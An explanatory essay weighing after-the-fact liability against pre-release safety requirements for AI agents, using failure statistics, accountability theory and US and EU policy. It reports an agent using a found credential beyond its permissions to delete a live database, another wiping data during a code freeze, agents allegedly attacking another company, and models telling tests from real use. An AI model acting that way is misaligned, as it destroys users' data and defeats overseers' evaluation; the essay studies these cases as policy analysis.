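# Can accountability after the fact replace predictability in governing AI systems?

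## What the question asks

AI agents are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks for a person or a company. They write code, answer customers, issue refunds and change records, often with nobody checking each step. They are also stochastic, meaning that the same input can lead to different outputs. A government has two broad options for dealing with the harm they may do. It can set ex ante requirements, such as testing, licensing or a compulsory safeguard, which a company must meet before any harm occurs. It can also rely on ex post liability, an obligation to pay damages or face punishment after harm has occurred. The question is whether liability, backed by good records and real sanctions, can replace prior requirements when neither the developer that trained the model nor the deployer that uses it can predict what an agent will do in a given case.

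### A deleted database

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, did this with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. It had been doing a routine job in a staging environment (a test copy of the system) when it ran into a credential error. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data. The token was intended for one limited function but carried broad permissions, Techzine reported. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9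 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). Rental businesses lost access to customer records and bookings, and the founder, Jer Crane, did not announce that the data was back until the following Monday.

An agent like this usually does what people want, which is why companies give it access to real systems. Nobody could have said on the morning of April 24 that it would delete a database that day, but the type of accident was not new. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from another company, Replit, had wiped a live database, including data on more than 1,200 executives, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. So by 2026 people in the industry could predict that some agent would delete somebody's database, but they could not say whose, and probably nobody had a good estimate of how often it would happen.

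### Three kinds of unpredictability

"Unpredictable" can mean three things, and liability works very differently for each. An agent's outputs may be random but its failure rate known, its failure rate may be unknown, or it may fail in a way nobody had thought of.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always takes the most probable token, yet outputs still vary, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced such variation to details like the number and version of the processors and how many requests they handle at once. These details change how the hardware rounds numbers, and a tiny difference in an early token can lead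 the model to a different line of reasoning.

Randomness of this sort need not trouble a regulator much, because the total number of failures is predictable even though individual failures are not. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 tasks, each failure is independent of the others, and a company runs 10 million tasks a year. The expected number of failures is the number of tasks, n, times the failure rate, p, which is 100. The standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)), or about 10, so the total will fall between 80 and 120 in roughly 19 years out of 20. If each failure costs $50,000, the company can expect to pay about $5 million a year and can budget for it as a shop budgets for theft. With a billion tasks a year, the company would expect 10,000 failures with a standard deviation of about 100, which is 1% of the total instead of 10%.

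That sum assumes that failures are independent. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numerical settings that training produced, so an input that makes one copy fail will tend to make the others fail too. Suppose the long-run average is still one failure in 100,000 tasks, but all the failures come from a single flaw, which some outside change (say, a new data format at a large cloud provider) exposes in one year out of 100. In that year, one task in 1,000 fails. A typical century then has 99 years with no failures and one year with 10,000. The average is still 100 a year, but the standard deviation is about 1,000, and the $5 million a year comes due as a single bill for $500 million. Growth no longer helps, because a hundred times as many tasks makes the bad year a hundred times worse.

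Even a very weak correlation between failures can widen the spread this much. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two tasks, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With 10 million tasks, a correlation of 0.00001 is enough to widen the spread from 10 to about 100. A shared flaw would affect a company's accounts in this way, but it is less clear how common such flaws are or how strongly the failures of real agents correlate. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warns that agents built on the same base model may fail together, but adds that there is limited evidence of this from deployed systems.

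The calculation also took the failure rate as given, but for most agents nobody knows it. By a standard rule of thumb, if a system passes n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. This is careful work by the field's standards, but a perfect record over the 825 general-assistant runs would have shown only that a model's failure rate was below about one in 275. The evidence would be weaker than even that figure suggests, because five runs of the same task are not independent trials. Existing safety standards require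 much lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite one that requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000, and an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

To measure consistency, the study scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Scores were low for every model, and two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in overall reliability. The newest models did violate the constraints of the customer-service test much less often than earlier ones, and serious violations were rare. Stated confidence also matched results more closely than it used to. On the general-assistant tasks, however, it became no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, so a user still has little warning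 of which particular case will go badly. The study covers two benchmarks and one software setup for each, and Bengio and colleagues point out that some faults appear only in real use. A failure rate measured in testing may therefore not hold in real use.

Nobody can estimate the rate of a kind of failure that no one has thought of, because the event to count hasn't been defined. Bengio and colleagues mention the worry that interacting agents may collude or behave in other novel ways. Once an unforeseen failure has happened and someone has published an account of it, it becomes a known danger with an unknown rate, as database deletion did after the Replit case. That change matters in court, where judges often ask whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the harm.

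### What counts as accountability

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) calls accountability "conceptually unsettled" in work on AI agents, and people use the word for very different things. The most influential definition comes from the study of government. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These include fines, civil remedies, criminal penalties and a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose consequences every time, but in Bovens's view they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

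When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, it produced a text listing the safety rules it had broken. That is an explanation of a sort, but nothing else on Bovens's list follows from it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that engineers can alter a system or limit its reach, but that institutional consequences do not bind it as they bind a person. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, however, hold that an artificial agent can be accountable, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it; Lechterman (2021) discusses their view in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*. This disagreement matters less here than it seems. Modifying an agent may correct a fault, but there is little reason to expect the prospect of modification to make the agent careful beforehand, so deterrence has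 to work on people and companies. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, similarly refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies Bovens's scheme to AI as a series of steps. Someone delegates a task to an AI system; a forum asks for an explanation; a responsible party answers; the two sides discuss the answer; the forum judges and, if necessary, imposes a sanction. Kun then adds a step that others usually leave out, updating the AI system, reasoning that sanctions exist to improve future behavior. He concludes that too much of today's AI is not accountable in this sense, partly because developers know far more than any forum and are powerful enough to refuse.

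Much also depends on which forum judges. Kun criticizes Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato, who argue for "permissionless innovation", in which companies release AI products without asking anyone and then answer for how well the products work. As Kun reads them, the forum is the customer and the sanction is to stop buying, which he calls "an extremely forgiving system of accountability" given the stakes and the speed at which harm could spread. This is a fair criticism of relying on customer feedback, but a court that can order a company to hand over documents and pay damages is a much stronger forum.

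Transparency is one of three ideas that are easy to confuse with accountability. Open records help a forum, but Bovens notes that they do not guarantee that anyone in particular will scrutinize them. Engineers often confuse the two. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), for example, supports what it calls accountability with journals that record an agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and human approvals. These journals are a very useful audit trail, but if no forum ever reads them, nobody has had to answer for what the agent did.

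Moral responsibility concerns whose act it was and who deserves blame for it. On one view, a person can fairly be held to account only if they are responsible. Lechterman contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a device has done without being at fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) adds that a society may designate an accountable party because it has the money to pay or is best able to explain the system. This looser link between accountability and fault suits AI. The paper also revisits four obstacles to accountability that Nissenbaum described in 1996: many people contribute to a system, developers dismiss errors as inevitable bugs, everyone blames the computer, and software companies disclaim liability in their terms of service. All four could arise in a case like PocketOS's,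 which involves an agent maker, a model developer, a cloud provider and a customer.

Liability is narrower than accountability. It is one of the consequences a forum can impose, and a company can bear it without explaining much of what it did. For example, a firm that settles a lawsuit on confidential terms pays, but other firms learn nothing from the case.

Lechterman also thinks accountability is limited, because it mainly serves to check whether people have complied with standards and cannot supply the standards, which remain unsettled for AI. He still thinks formal mechanisms can expose and discourage egregious wrongdoing before people agree on the remaining standards. Accountability's inability to supply standards is a problem for anyone who wants liability to replace prior rules, because courts use those rules as one source for the standard of care.

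### The legal tools

Some forms of liability need such a standard more than others. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks. In the PocketOS case, a court would ask, for instance, whether it was careless to leave a powerful token where an agent could find it. Strict liability applies to whoever caused the harm, even if they took reasonable care, so the parties argue about causation instead of conduct. Product liability makes the manufacturer or seller of a defective product liable for the injuries it causes. Legal systems differ on whether software counts as a product and on what makes a design defective. Regulatory sanctions are fines, orders and bans that a public agency imposes for breaking a rule, even when no victim sues.

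Ex ante requirements apply before harm occurs. Under the EU's AI Act, as Kun notes, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before deployment and on a continuing basis afterwards. Such requirements depend on prediction, since an assessor has to judge from tests how a system will behave. Other requirements depend on it very little. For example, a rule that no agent may delete stored data until a person confirms the command would have stopped the PocketOS deletion whatever the model produced, provided the software enforced the rule. Unpredictability is therefore a weaker argument against safeguards that limit damage than against tests meant to predict it.

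The line between before and after is also not entirely sharp, because companies that expect a forum to judge them will often adjust in advance. Bovens counts this among the effects of accountability, and the case for replacing predictability with accountability rests on it.

### What substitution would require

Accountability can replace prior requirements only if it does at least as well as they do on three tests.

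Liability has to compensate victims. Prior requirements compensate nobody but reduce the number of victims, so the fair measure is the loss that victims are left to bear themselves. Liability passes this test if that loss is no greater than it would be under the requirements. This looks achievable for steady, independent failures, because whoever pays can predict the amount and insurers can pool the risk. But in the $500 million year, a small company would go bankrupt long before it had paid everyone.

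To replace predictability, accountability after the fact has to deter carelessness. The sanctions that developers and deployers expect must make them take at least as much care, and avoid at least as much risky activity, as predictability requirements would have. Expected sanctions shrink if victims cannot tell what harmed them or if the company has little to lose.

Accountability after the fact also has to correct faults. Once a fault appears, someone must trace it and fix it wherever it exists, so that no more people suffer from it than would have under prior requirements. This can go well, as in an audit Kun describes of pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates by algorithm. The auditors agreed to give the company 30 days to repair any problem before they published. Correction can also be slow. In Houston, teachers won a court case against a secret algorithm that rated their work,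 but only about a decade after the school district introduced it. The PocketOS deletion, nine months after the Replit deletion, is a weaker sign of the same problem, because the two cases involved different vendors and one pair of accidents is little evidence of a trend.

Accountability after the fact can replace predictability only if it both compensates victims and corrects the faults that harmed them. It should be compared with advance regulation as it works in practice, which may be a low standard. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The answer may also depend on the kind of harm.

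Courts are already facing such cases. *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (PYMNTS, November 2026) reported that California's attorney general was suing OpenAI over 700 agents that allegedly attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. People who would rely on liability would let companies release such systems and make them pay for any harm that follows. People who would require safety first would make companies show that a system is acceptably safe, or fit it with specified safeguards, before exposing anyone outside the company to it. Others would combine the two, using prior requirements where liability is likely to fail one of the three tests and liability for the rest.

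## The case for relying on liability and sanctions

A trucking company cannot predict which of its drivers will crash next year, but it can make crashes rarer by maintaining the brakes and limiting night driving. If it has to pay for the crashes, it will probably do both. The case for liability applies the same reasoning to companies that build or run AI agents. Deterrence requires only that whoever pays for harm can change how often it occurs, even if no one can predict a particular output.

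### Why the company need not predict outputs

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard economic model of liability. Let x be the amount a company spends on care in a year, H the size of the harm its agent might do, and p(x) the chance that the harm occurs that year. More care lowers p, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The total cost to society is x + p(x)H, the spending on care plus the average harm.

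Under strict liability, the company pays H whenever the harm occurs, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)H. The level of care that minimizes the company's cost is therefore also the best one for society. The company will add care until another dollar spent on it would prevent only a dollar of expected harm, which happens when −p′(x)H = 1.

Suppose a company's AI agent could cause at most one accident a year, which would cost other people $10 million. A safeguard that costs $150,000 a year would cut the annual chance of an accident from 4% to 1%. Without the safeguard, the company expects to pay $400,000 a year in damages. With it, the company expects to pay $100,000 in damages plus $150,000 for the safeguard, or $250,000 in all. The company therefore buys the safeguard, even though it can't predict whether an accident will happen this year or what the agent would do to cause one.

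The company doesn't need exact figures for the two chances either. The safeguard pays for itself if it cuts the annual chance by more than 1.5 percentage points ($150,000 divided by $10 million), so a company that estimates the cut at anywhere from two to ten points will make the same decision. This partly answers the worry that nobody knows the failure rates of most agents. A company that can't tell whether the cut is one point or three may still choose badly, but liability gives it much more reason to pay for tests to find out than it would have if the victims bore the loss.

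Unforeseen failures are harder to guard against because nobody can design a safeguard specifically for them. But some precautions work against many kinds of failure. Narrow permissions and separate backups, for example, would limit the damage from an agent that deletes data for a reason no engineer had considered. Shavell's result also covers precautions that reduce the severity of harm rather than its frequency, so a company that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to take these too.

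Under strict liability, Shavell notes, courts need only observe the harm. Under negligence, they must also determine how much care the company took and how much would have been best, which generally requires knowing p(x). Courts then face the prediction problem again. A negligence rule also cannot enforce precautions that courts cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror, and an equivalent for AI might be how seriously engineers take an odd test result. A company that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to take even these precautions.

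### When harm goes unpaid

The incentive weakens if some harms never lead to payment. A victim may not realize that an AI system was involved, or a lawsuit may cost more than it would bring in. If only a third of accidents lead to payment, the company in the example no longer buys the safeguard.

| | Expected yearly cost without the safeguard | Expected yearly cost with it | Does the company buy it? |
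|---|---|---|---|
| Every accident leads to payment | $400,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| One accident in three does | $133,000 | $183,000 | No |
| One in three does, and courts triple the damages | $400,000 | $250,000 | Yes |

The last row applies a general rule, which is to divide damages by the chance of payment. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. On this view, the extra damages depend little on how badly the company behaved. As they point out, US law puts more weight on how reprehensible the conduct was and on the defendant's wealth, so a court might refuse to triple damages just because a company was hard to catch.

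Courts would also struggle to choose the multiplier, because they don't see the harms that nobody reports. If the true share is one in ten, tripling is not enough and the company again goes without the safeguard. *Deterrence and Damages* adds that a company's chance of punishment usually falls as its behavior improves, so it matters whether courts base the multiplier on each defendant's own chance or on the average for all defendants. A company gains more from improving under an average multiplier, because it becomes less likely to pay and the multiplier doesn't rise to offset that.

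Better records are an alternative to larger damages. In the example, the company buys the safeguard if it expects to pay for more than half of its accidents. Audit trails that raised that share from a third to 60% would therefore lead it to buy the safeguard, as the multiplier does, without requiring courts to guess how many harms they had missed. Supporters of liability should therefore care a good deal about logs and incident reports.

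### How much risky activity there is

Liability affects how much a company does as well as how carefully it does it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has proposed punitive damages for AI risks, uses driving as an example in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). A driver who must pay for any harm they cause has a reason not to text or speed, and not to make unnecessary trips.

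Suppose the company can send its agent to an additional client, who would bring in $200,000 a year. Each client requires its own $150,000 safeguard, and $100,000 of expected harm remains even with it. Under strict liability, the company faces the full cost of $250,000 and turns the work down, which is the right decision if nobody else benefits. Under negligence, it avoids liability by buying the safeguard, so its cost is $150,000. It takes the client and makes $50,000, while other people bear an expected loss of $100,000.

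In Shavell's notation, b(z) is the benefit from doing the activity z times and x* is the best level of care. Activity should grow until b′(z) = x* + p(x*)H, where p(x*)H is the expected harm that remains after reasonable care. Under negligence, activity grows too far, until b′(z) = x*, which leaves out that harm. For stochastic systems the remaining harm may be large, since reasonable care will lower an agent's failure rate but is unlikely to bring it to zero.

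American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. In *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts*, Shavell (2018) agrees that strict liability should be limited to dangerous activities but calls the further restriction to uncommon ones a mistake. If courts kept that restriction, strict liability could stop applying to AI agents once they became common, just as the total harm from them was growing.

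### The fear of too much liability

Some critics worry instead that liability would suppress useful technology. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that American software developed behind an implicit "liability wall". Developers disclaim responsibility in their terms of service, and most tort law concerns physical harm. He thinks tort liability could bring the industry's dynamism to a halt, and he lists other innovations that had liability waivers, including COVID vaccines and SpaceX launches. In replies to readers on Hyperdimensional, he adds that judges and juries have a poor record on technical questions.

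The model gives this worry some support. If juries tend to award twice the true harm, the company in the example would pay up to $600,000 a year for a safeguard that prevents only $300,000 of expected harm. Strict liability can also discourage worthwhile activity when outsiders share in the benefits. If the new client's work were worth another $100,000 to people who pay the company nothing, it would be worth doing, but the company would still turn it down. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence for foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products) partly because it takes more account of such benefits. This is a good reason for caution about applying strict liability to everything an AI system does. It is a weaker reason in the case of an agent that handles one company's refunds, because most of the benefit goes to the company and its customers.

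COVID vaccines had to pass regulatory review before the public could receive them, and the US government licenses rocket launches, so Ball's examples don't show that innovation needs freedom from both liability and regulation. One compromise he considers would similarly have a central regulator set standards and give companies protection from lawsuits in return. Another would protect companies that follow industry best practices. Both make standards set in advance more important, so anyone who wants less liability for these reasons has to say who will write those standards.

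Ball would prefer that AI systems negotiate contracts dividing the risk between a developer and its business customers. That could work well between those two parties, who can set a price for the risk. But as one reader replied, the hard cases involve people who have no contract with the developer. Ball says the contracts could include compensation for such people, and that lawmakers could set minimum terms. However, bystanders don't take part in the negotiation, so their protection would depend mostly on those minimum terms. Ball also concedes that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to guard against catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme costs. This concession weakens the case for liability more than his worry about software's dynamism does.

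### Knowledge, aging rules and capture

Developers know more about their own systems than regulators or courts do. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that regulation fails to reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator does not know enough about the risk. Suppose a second company uses an agent that can read records but not change them, and the same $150,000 safeguard would cut its annual chance of a $10 million accident from 0.5% to 0.2%. The safeguard would prevent $30,000 of expected harm, so requiring it of everyone would waste $120,000 a year at this company. Liability would lead the first company to buy the safeguard and the second to go without it, and no official would have to know which company needed it. This depends on the companies knowing their own risks, which they may not know well. Shavell did not conclude that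 liability should replace regulation, because liability has defects of its own.

Rules set in advance may also go out of date. A rule written for chatbots that answer questions may not cover agents that delete files, while a duty to pay for harm covers both without amendment. Lior (2024) notes in *Holding AI Accountable* that courts adapted tort law to the internet without replacing it, and sees no reason why they could not do the same for AI. But courts adapt slowly. When Senator Josh Hawley suggested at a Senate hearing in May 2023 that lawsuits might be enough, the AI researcher Gary Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of litigation is powerful in itself (transcript reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*). A company can respond to that threat long before a court rules, but it needs some idea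 of what the court will decide.

Hawley preferred lawsuits mainly because he thought agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". A company that helps to write the rules can make them easy for itself and expensive for smaller rivals. Private lawsuits are harder to capture, because any of thousands of victims can bring one and different judges and juries decide them. But companies can instead lobby the legislature to limit lawsuits. OpenAI, for example, backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms caused by AI, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026).

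### Fixing every copy after one accident

Accountability after the fact has an advantage with AI that it lacks with most products, because a repair made after one accident can protect every later user. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for all customers at once, whereas a carmaker that finds a faulty brake has to ask every owner to bring the car in. Copies of a model share the same weights, so they fail together, but one repair can also be applied to all of them.

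In the $500 million year described earlier, the agent fails only about 27 times a day, so a company that noticed on the first day and withdrew it would owe around $1.4 million. Strict liability therefore gives the company a very strong reason to watch for a sudden rise in failures and to keep a way of switching the agent off.

This works only if the failures are visible and spread over time. An agent that quietly corrupts records may run for months before anyone notices, and a flaw that affects every copy within the same hour leaves no time to react. A patch is also less certain to work on a language model than on ordinary software, because engineers usually can't find a single line that caused the failure, and retraining may suppress it in some situations but not others. It is often better to fix something outside the model. In the PocketOS case, a token with narrower permissions would have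 prevented the deletion, but the model developer had no control over those permissions. Liability therefore has to extend to whichever company can make the repair.

Developers who publish their models' weights can't withdraw them, since anyone may keep a copy. FedScoop reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a leading supporter of liability, also wants more open-source models built in the United States. The two policies are compatible, but the argument that developers can withdraw a model quickly largely fails for models whose weights are public.

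### Who holds this view, and how far

David Sacks comes closest to saying that liability should replace rules set in advance. He was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down, but should stop asking for an antitrust waiver and for an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline them. He also said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), so his opposition to new rules rests partly on a low estimate of the danger. Someone who shared his view of liability but thought the danger much greater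 might well reach a different conclusion.

Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". He said AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability and urged Congress not to grant one. That description fits OpenAI, which supported the Illinois bill, better than Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked days earlier for a narrow waiver covering safety conversations between companies. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent later called the attack on Hugging Face the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and said the labs could slow down whenever they wanted.

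Bessent sees some role for government before harm occurs. His department helps oversee Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reported in October that he also said the US would propose an AI incident warning system with China. Neither is a safety requirement for AI developers, but both suggest that he does not expect lawsuits to be enough on their own.

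President Trump has rejected new safeguards and said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On October 9 his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. The administration now demands reports as well as damages, which makes sense under a liability approach because a company seldom pays for harm that nobody discovers. But it is hard for a company to factor unspecified consequences into its decisions.

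Hawley began near Sacks's position and moved away from it. At the 2023 hearing, he asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" and proposed a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*, 2023). By June, his principles for legislation combined a right to sue with fines for collecting sensitive personal data without consent (Axios, *Scoop*, 2023). In September, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal published a framework that kept private lawsuits but added licensing, testing before deployment and an independent oversight body. It included conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, a direct response to the danger of capture (AGORA, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*). Within four months of the hearing, Hawley had stopped offering lawsuits as a substitute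 for an agency.

Others want more attention to remedies without reducing prevention. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that even sophisticated risk assessments cannot reliably predict harms that emerge only in real use, and that scholars have neglected what should happen afterwards, such as who pays and how quickly. Tran considers strict liability and pooled compensation funds as models. Tran largely shares the premise behind relying on liability, that prediction has limits, but concludes that prevention alone is insufficient.

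Sacks and Bessent argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, but the model's best results come from strict liability, and negligence is the dominant rule in the United States. Even product liability is not always strict. Ball points out that since 1998 the leading guidance for American judges has been to assess a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. Under that test, a court would have to decide how a safer agent would have been designed and how much harm it would have prevented, using failure rates that perhaps nobody has measured. The European Union is moving closer to the model by treating standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026, but it is keeping the requirements that companies must meet before harm occurs.

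## The case for requiring safety before release

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan notes that in September 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI. He thought then that detailed rules might be premature because researchers understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities had not appeared. By 2026 he thought those capabilities were appearing. He now calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. He wants a law that makes developers investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, with liability supporting those requirements instead of replacing them.

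### Why liability would come second

Ramakrishnan argues that no liability rule can fix two problems. A company that may face lawsuits has a reason not to look for risks, and it cannot pay for harm that exceeds its assets. Both problems exist outside AI, but most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so everyone else depends on those companies to find the dangers.

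He suggests that a legislature could add damages when a developer failed to disclose an incident or hired no independent auditors, and could make directors pay personally after a catastrophe. He thinks these ideas deserve study but probably would not offset the bad incentives. He offers no measurements to support that judgment, so readers can reasonably disagree. The shortage of outside experts is also a problem for regulators. Their main advantage over courts is that they can demand documents and tests before anyone gets hurt, while a court usually has to wait for a plaintiff.

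In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (May 2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung gave tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary, role". They would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. One reason is that some harms don't lead to damages. An AI system that floods an election with false stories may injure nobody in a way that a court recognizes, and tripling damages has no effect when a court awards none. Courts also develop the law slowly, partly because most cases settle before judgment.

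The effect of liability also depends on each company's own estimate of its risks. Suppose five companies could each release a similar model that would earn $60 million and do $100 million of expected harm. They estimate the harm at $40 million, $70 million, $100 million, $130 million and $160 million. The average estimate is correct, and four of the companies stay out because they expect to pay more than they would earn. The most optimistic company releases its model, and other people suffer the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins the auction. A safeguard that every company must install does not depend on the most optimistic company's estimate.

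Supporters of requiring safety before release would still keep tort law under a strong regulator. Courts treat a broken safety rule as evidence of negligence. They can also find a company careless even if it followed every rule, which gives companies a reason to do more than regulators ask.

### Risks that companies cannot foresee or control

Unpredictable systems also cause trouble for regulators who already supervise companies closely. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU's AI Act and UK rules on online content, data protection and financial services. It argues that in each case, regulators hold a company responsible on the assumption that its people can foresee the risks, control them and explain any failure. UK financial rules make this explicit by assigning responsibility to named senior managers.

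AI agents weaken all three parts of that assumption. The user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, so the user may not foresee what it will do. Companies already answer for employees, who can also be unpredictable, but Reed and colleagues point out that an agent does not reason as a person does and may tolerate risks its user would never accept. When asked to explain a decision, an agent will give a plausible account that may not be true.

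Knowledge about an AI system is also divided among companies. The developer knows the model's limitations, the company that adapts it for an industry knows that industry, and the final user knows the task. Commercial confidentiality keeps them from telling each other everything. A bank may therefore be legally responsible for a risk that only its supplier could have noticed, or for one that arises only when the parts work together. The paper proposes extending regulation to suppliers, even though Microsoft, a large supplier, funded the research.

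Retrospective supervision normally works by learning from breaches. A company reports what went wrong, the regulator establishes why, and other companies learn what to guard against. When an agent causes the breach, the explanation may be unreliable and the same input may not reproduce the failure. Reed and colleagues add that one breach is weak evidence of whether the same agent, or a similar one, will cause another. They conclude that retrospective supervision stops working as a way to manage risk.

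That conclusion is too broad, because regulators can still draw lessons about the systems around a model, even if they can draw few about the model itself. For example, companies could learn from the PocketOS deletion to narrow their tokens' permissions without knowing why the agent acted as it did. Liability could also still compensate victims, since a court applying strict liability does not need to know the agent's reasons. The argument mainly weakens the claim that accountability will correct faults.

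The argument also poses a problem for anyone who wants companies to assess risks in advance, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge. If neither the risk nor the setting is known, they write, designing safeguards is "largely a matter of informed guesswork". They therefore put less weight on paperwork before release than on technical limits to what an agent can do, records that people can inspect while it runs, and authority to suspend it.

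### What the requirements consist of

A law could require developers to test a system before release, add safeguards, limit who may use it at first or submit it to outside evaluation. It could also give a government the power to block release. Developers already do most of these things voluntarily, so their current practice gives some idea of what a law would require.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes tests of what the model can do and what it tends to do. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It then released the model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Only vetted people and organizations get direct access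 to Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards in those areas. A law could require such an arrangement, and an agency could check whether the vetting was serious.

Outside evaluation is less independent today than the name suggests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the published summary. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they worked only from Anthropic's own internal report and expected different terms in future. Ramakrishnan worries that evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill for access have a strong reason not to offend it, and that many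 of them used to work for the labs. A legal right of access would end the dependence on goodwill, but evaluators could still have personal ties to the labs.

An evaluator who cannot block a release can only advise. The power to block is the most controversial requirement, because an official who uses it may keep a useful product from everyone.

### The rules in Europe and the United States

The EU has given itself that power for general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, developers must document how they trained and tested these models. If a model poses systemic risks, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The Act lets the Commission demand information, evaluate a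 model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need approval to release a model, so this is not a licensing system.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, come closer to prior approval. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU postponed the deadline for standalone systems in the Act's eight high-risk categories by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. AI built into products that EU safety law already covers has until August 2028. The duties on risk management, data and human oversight stayed the same. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels "only bought (itself)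 more time".

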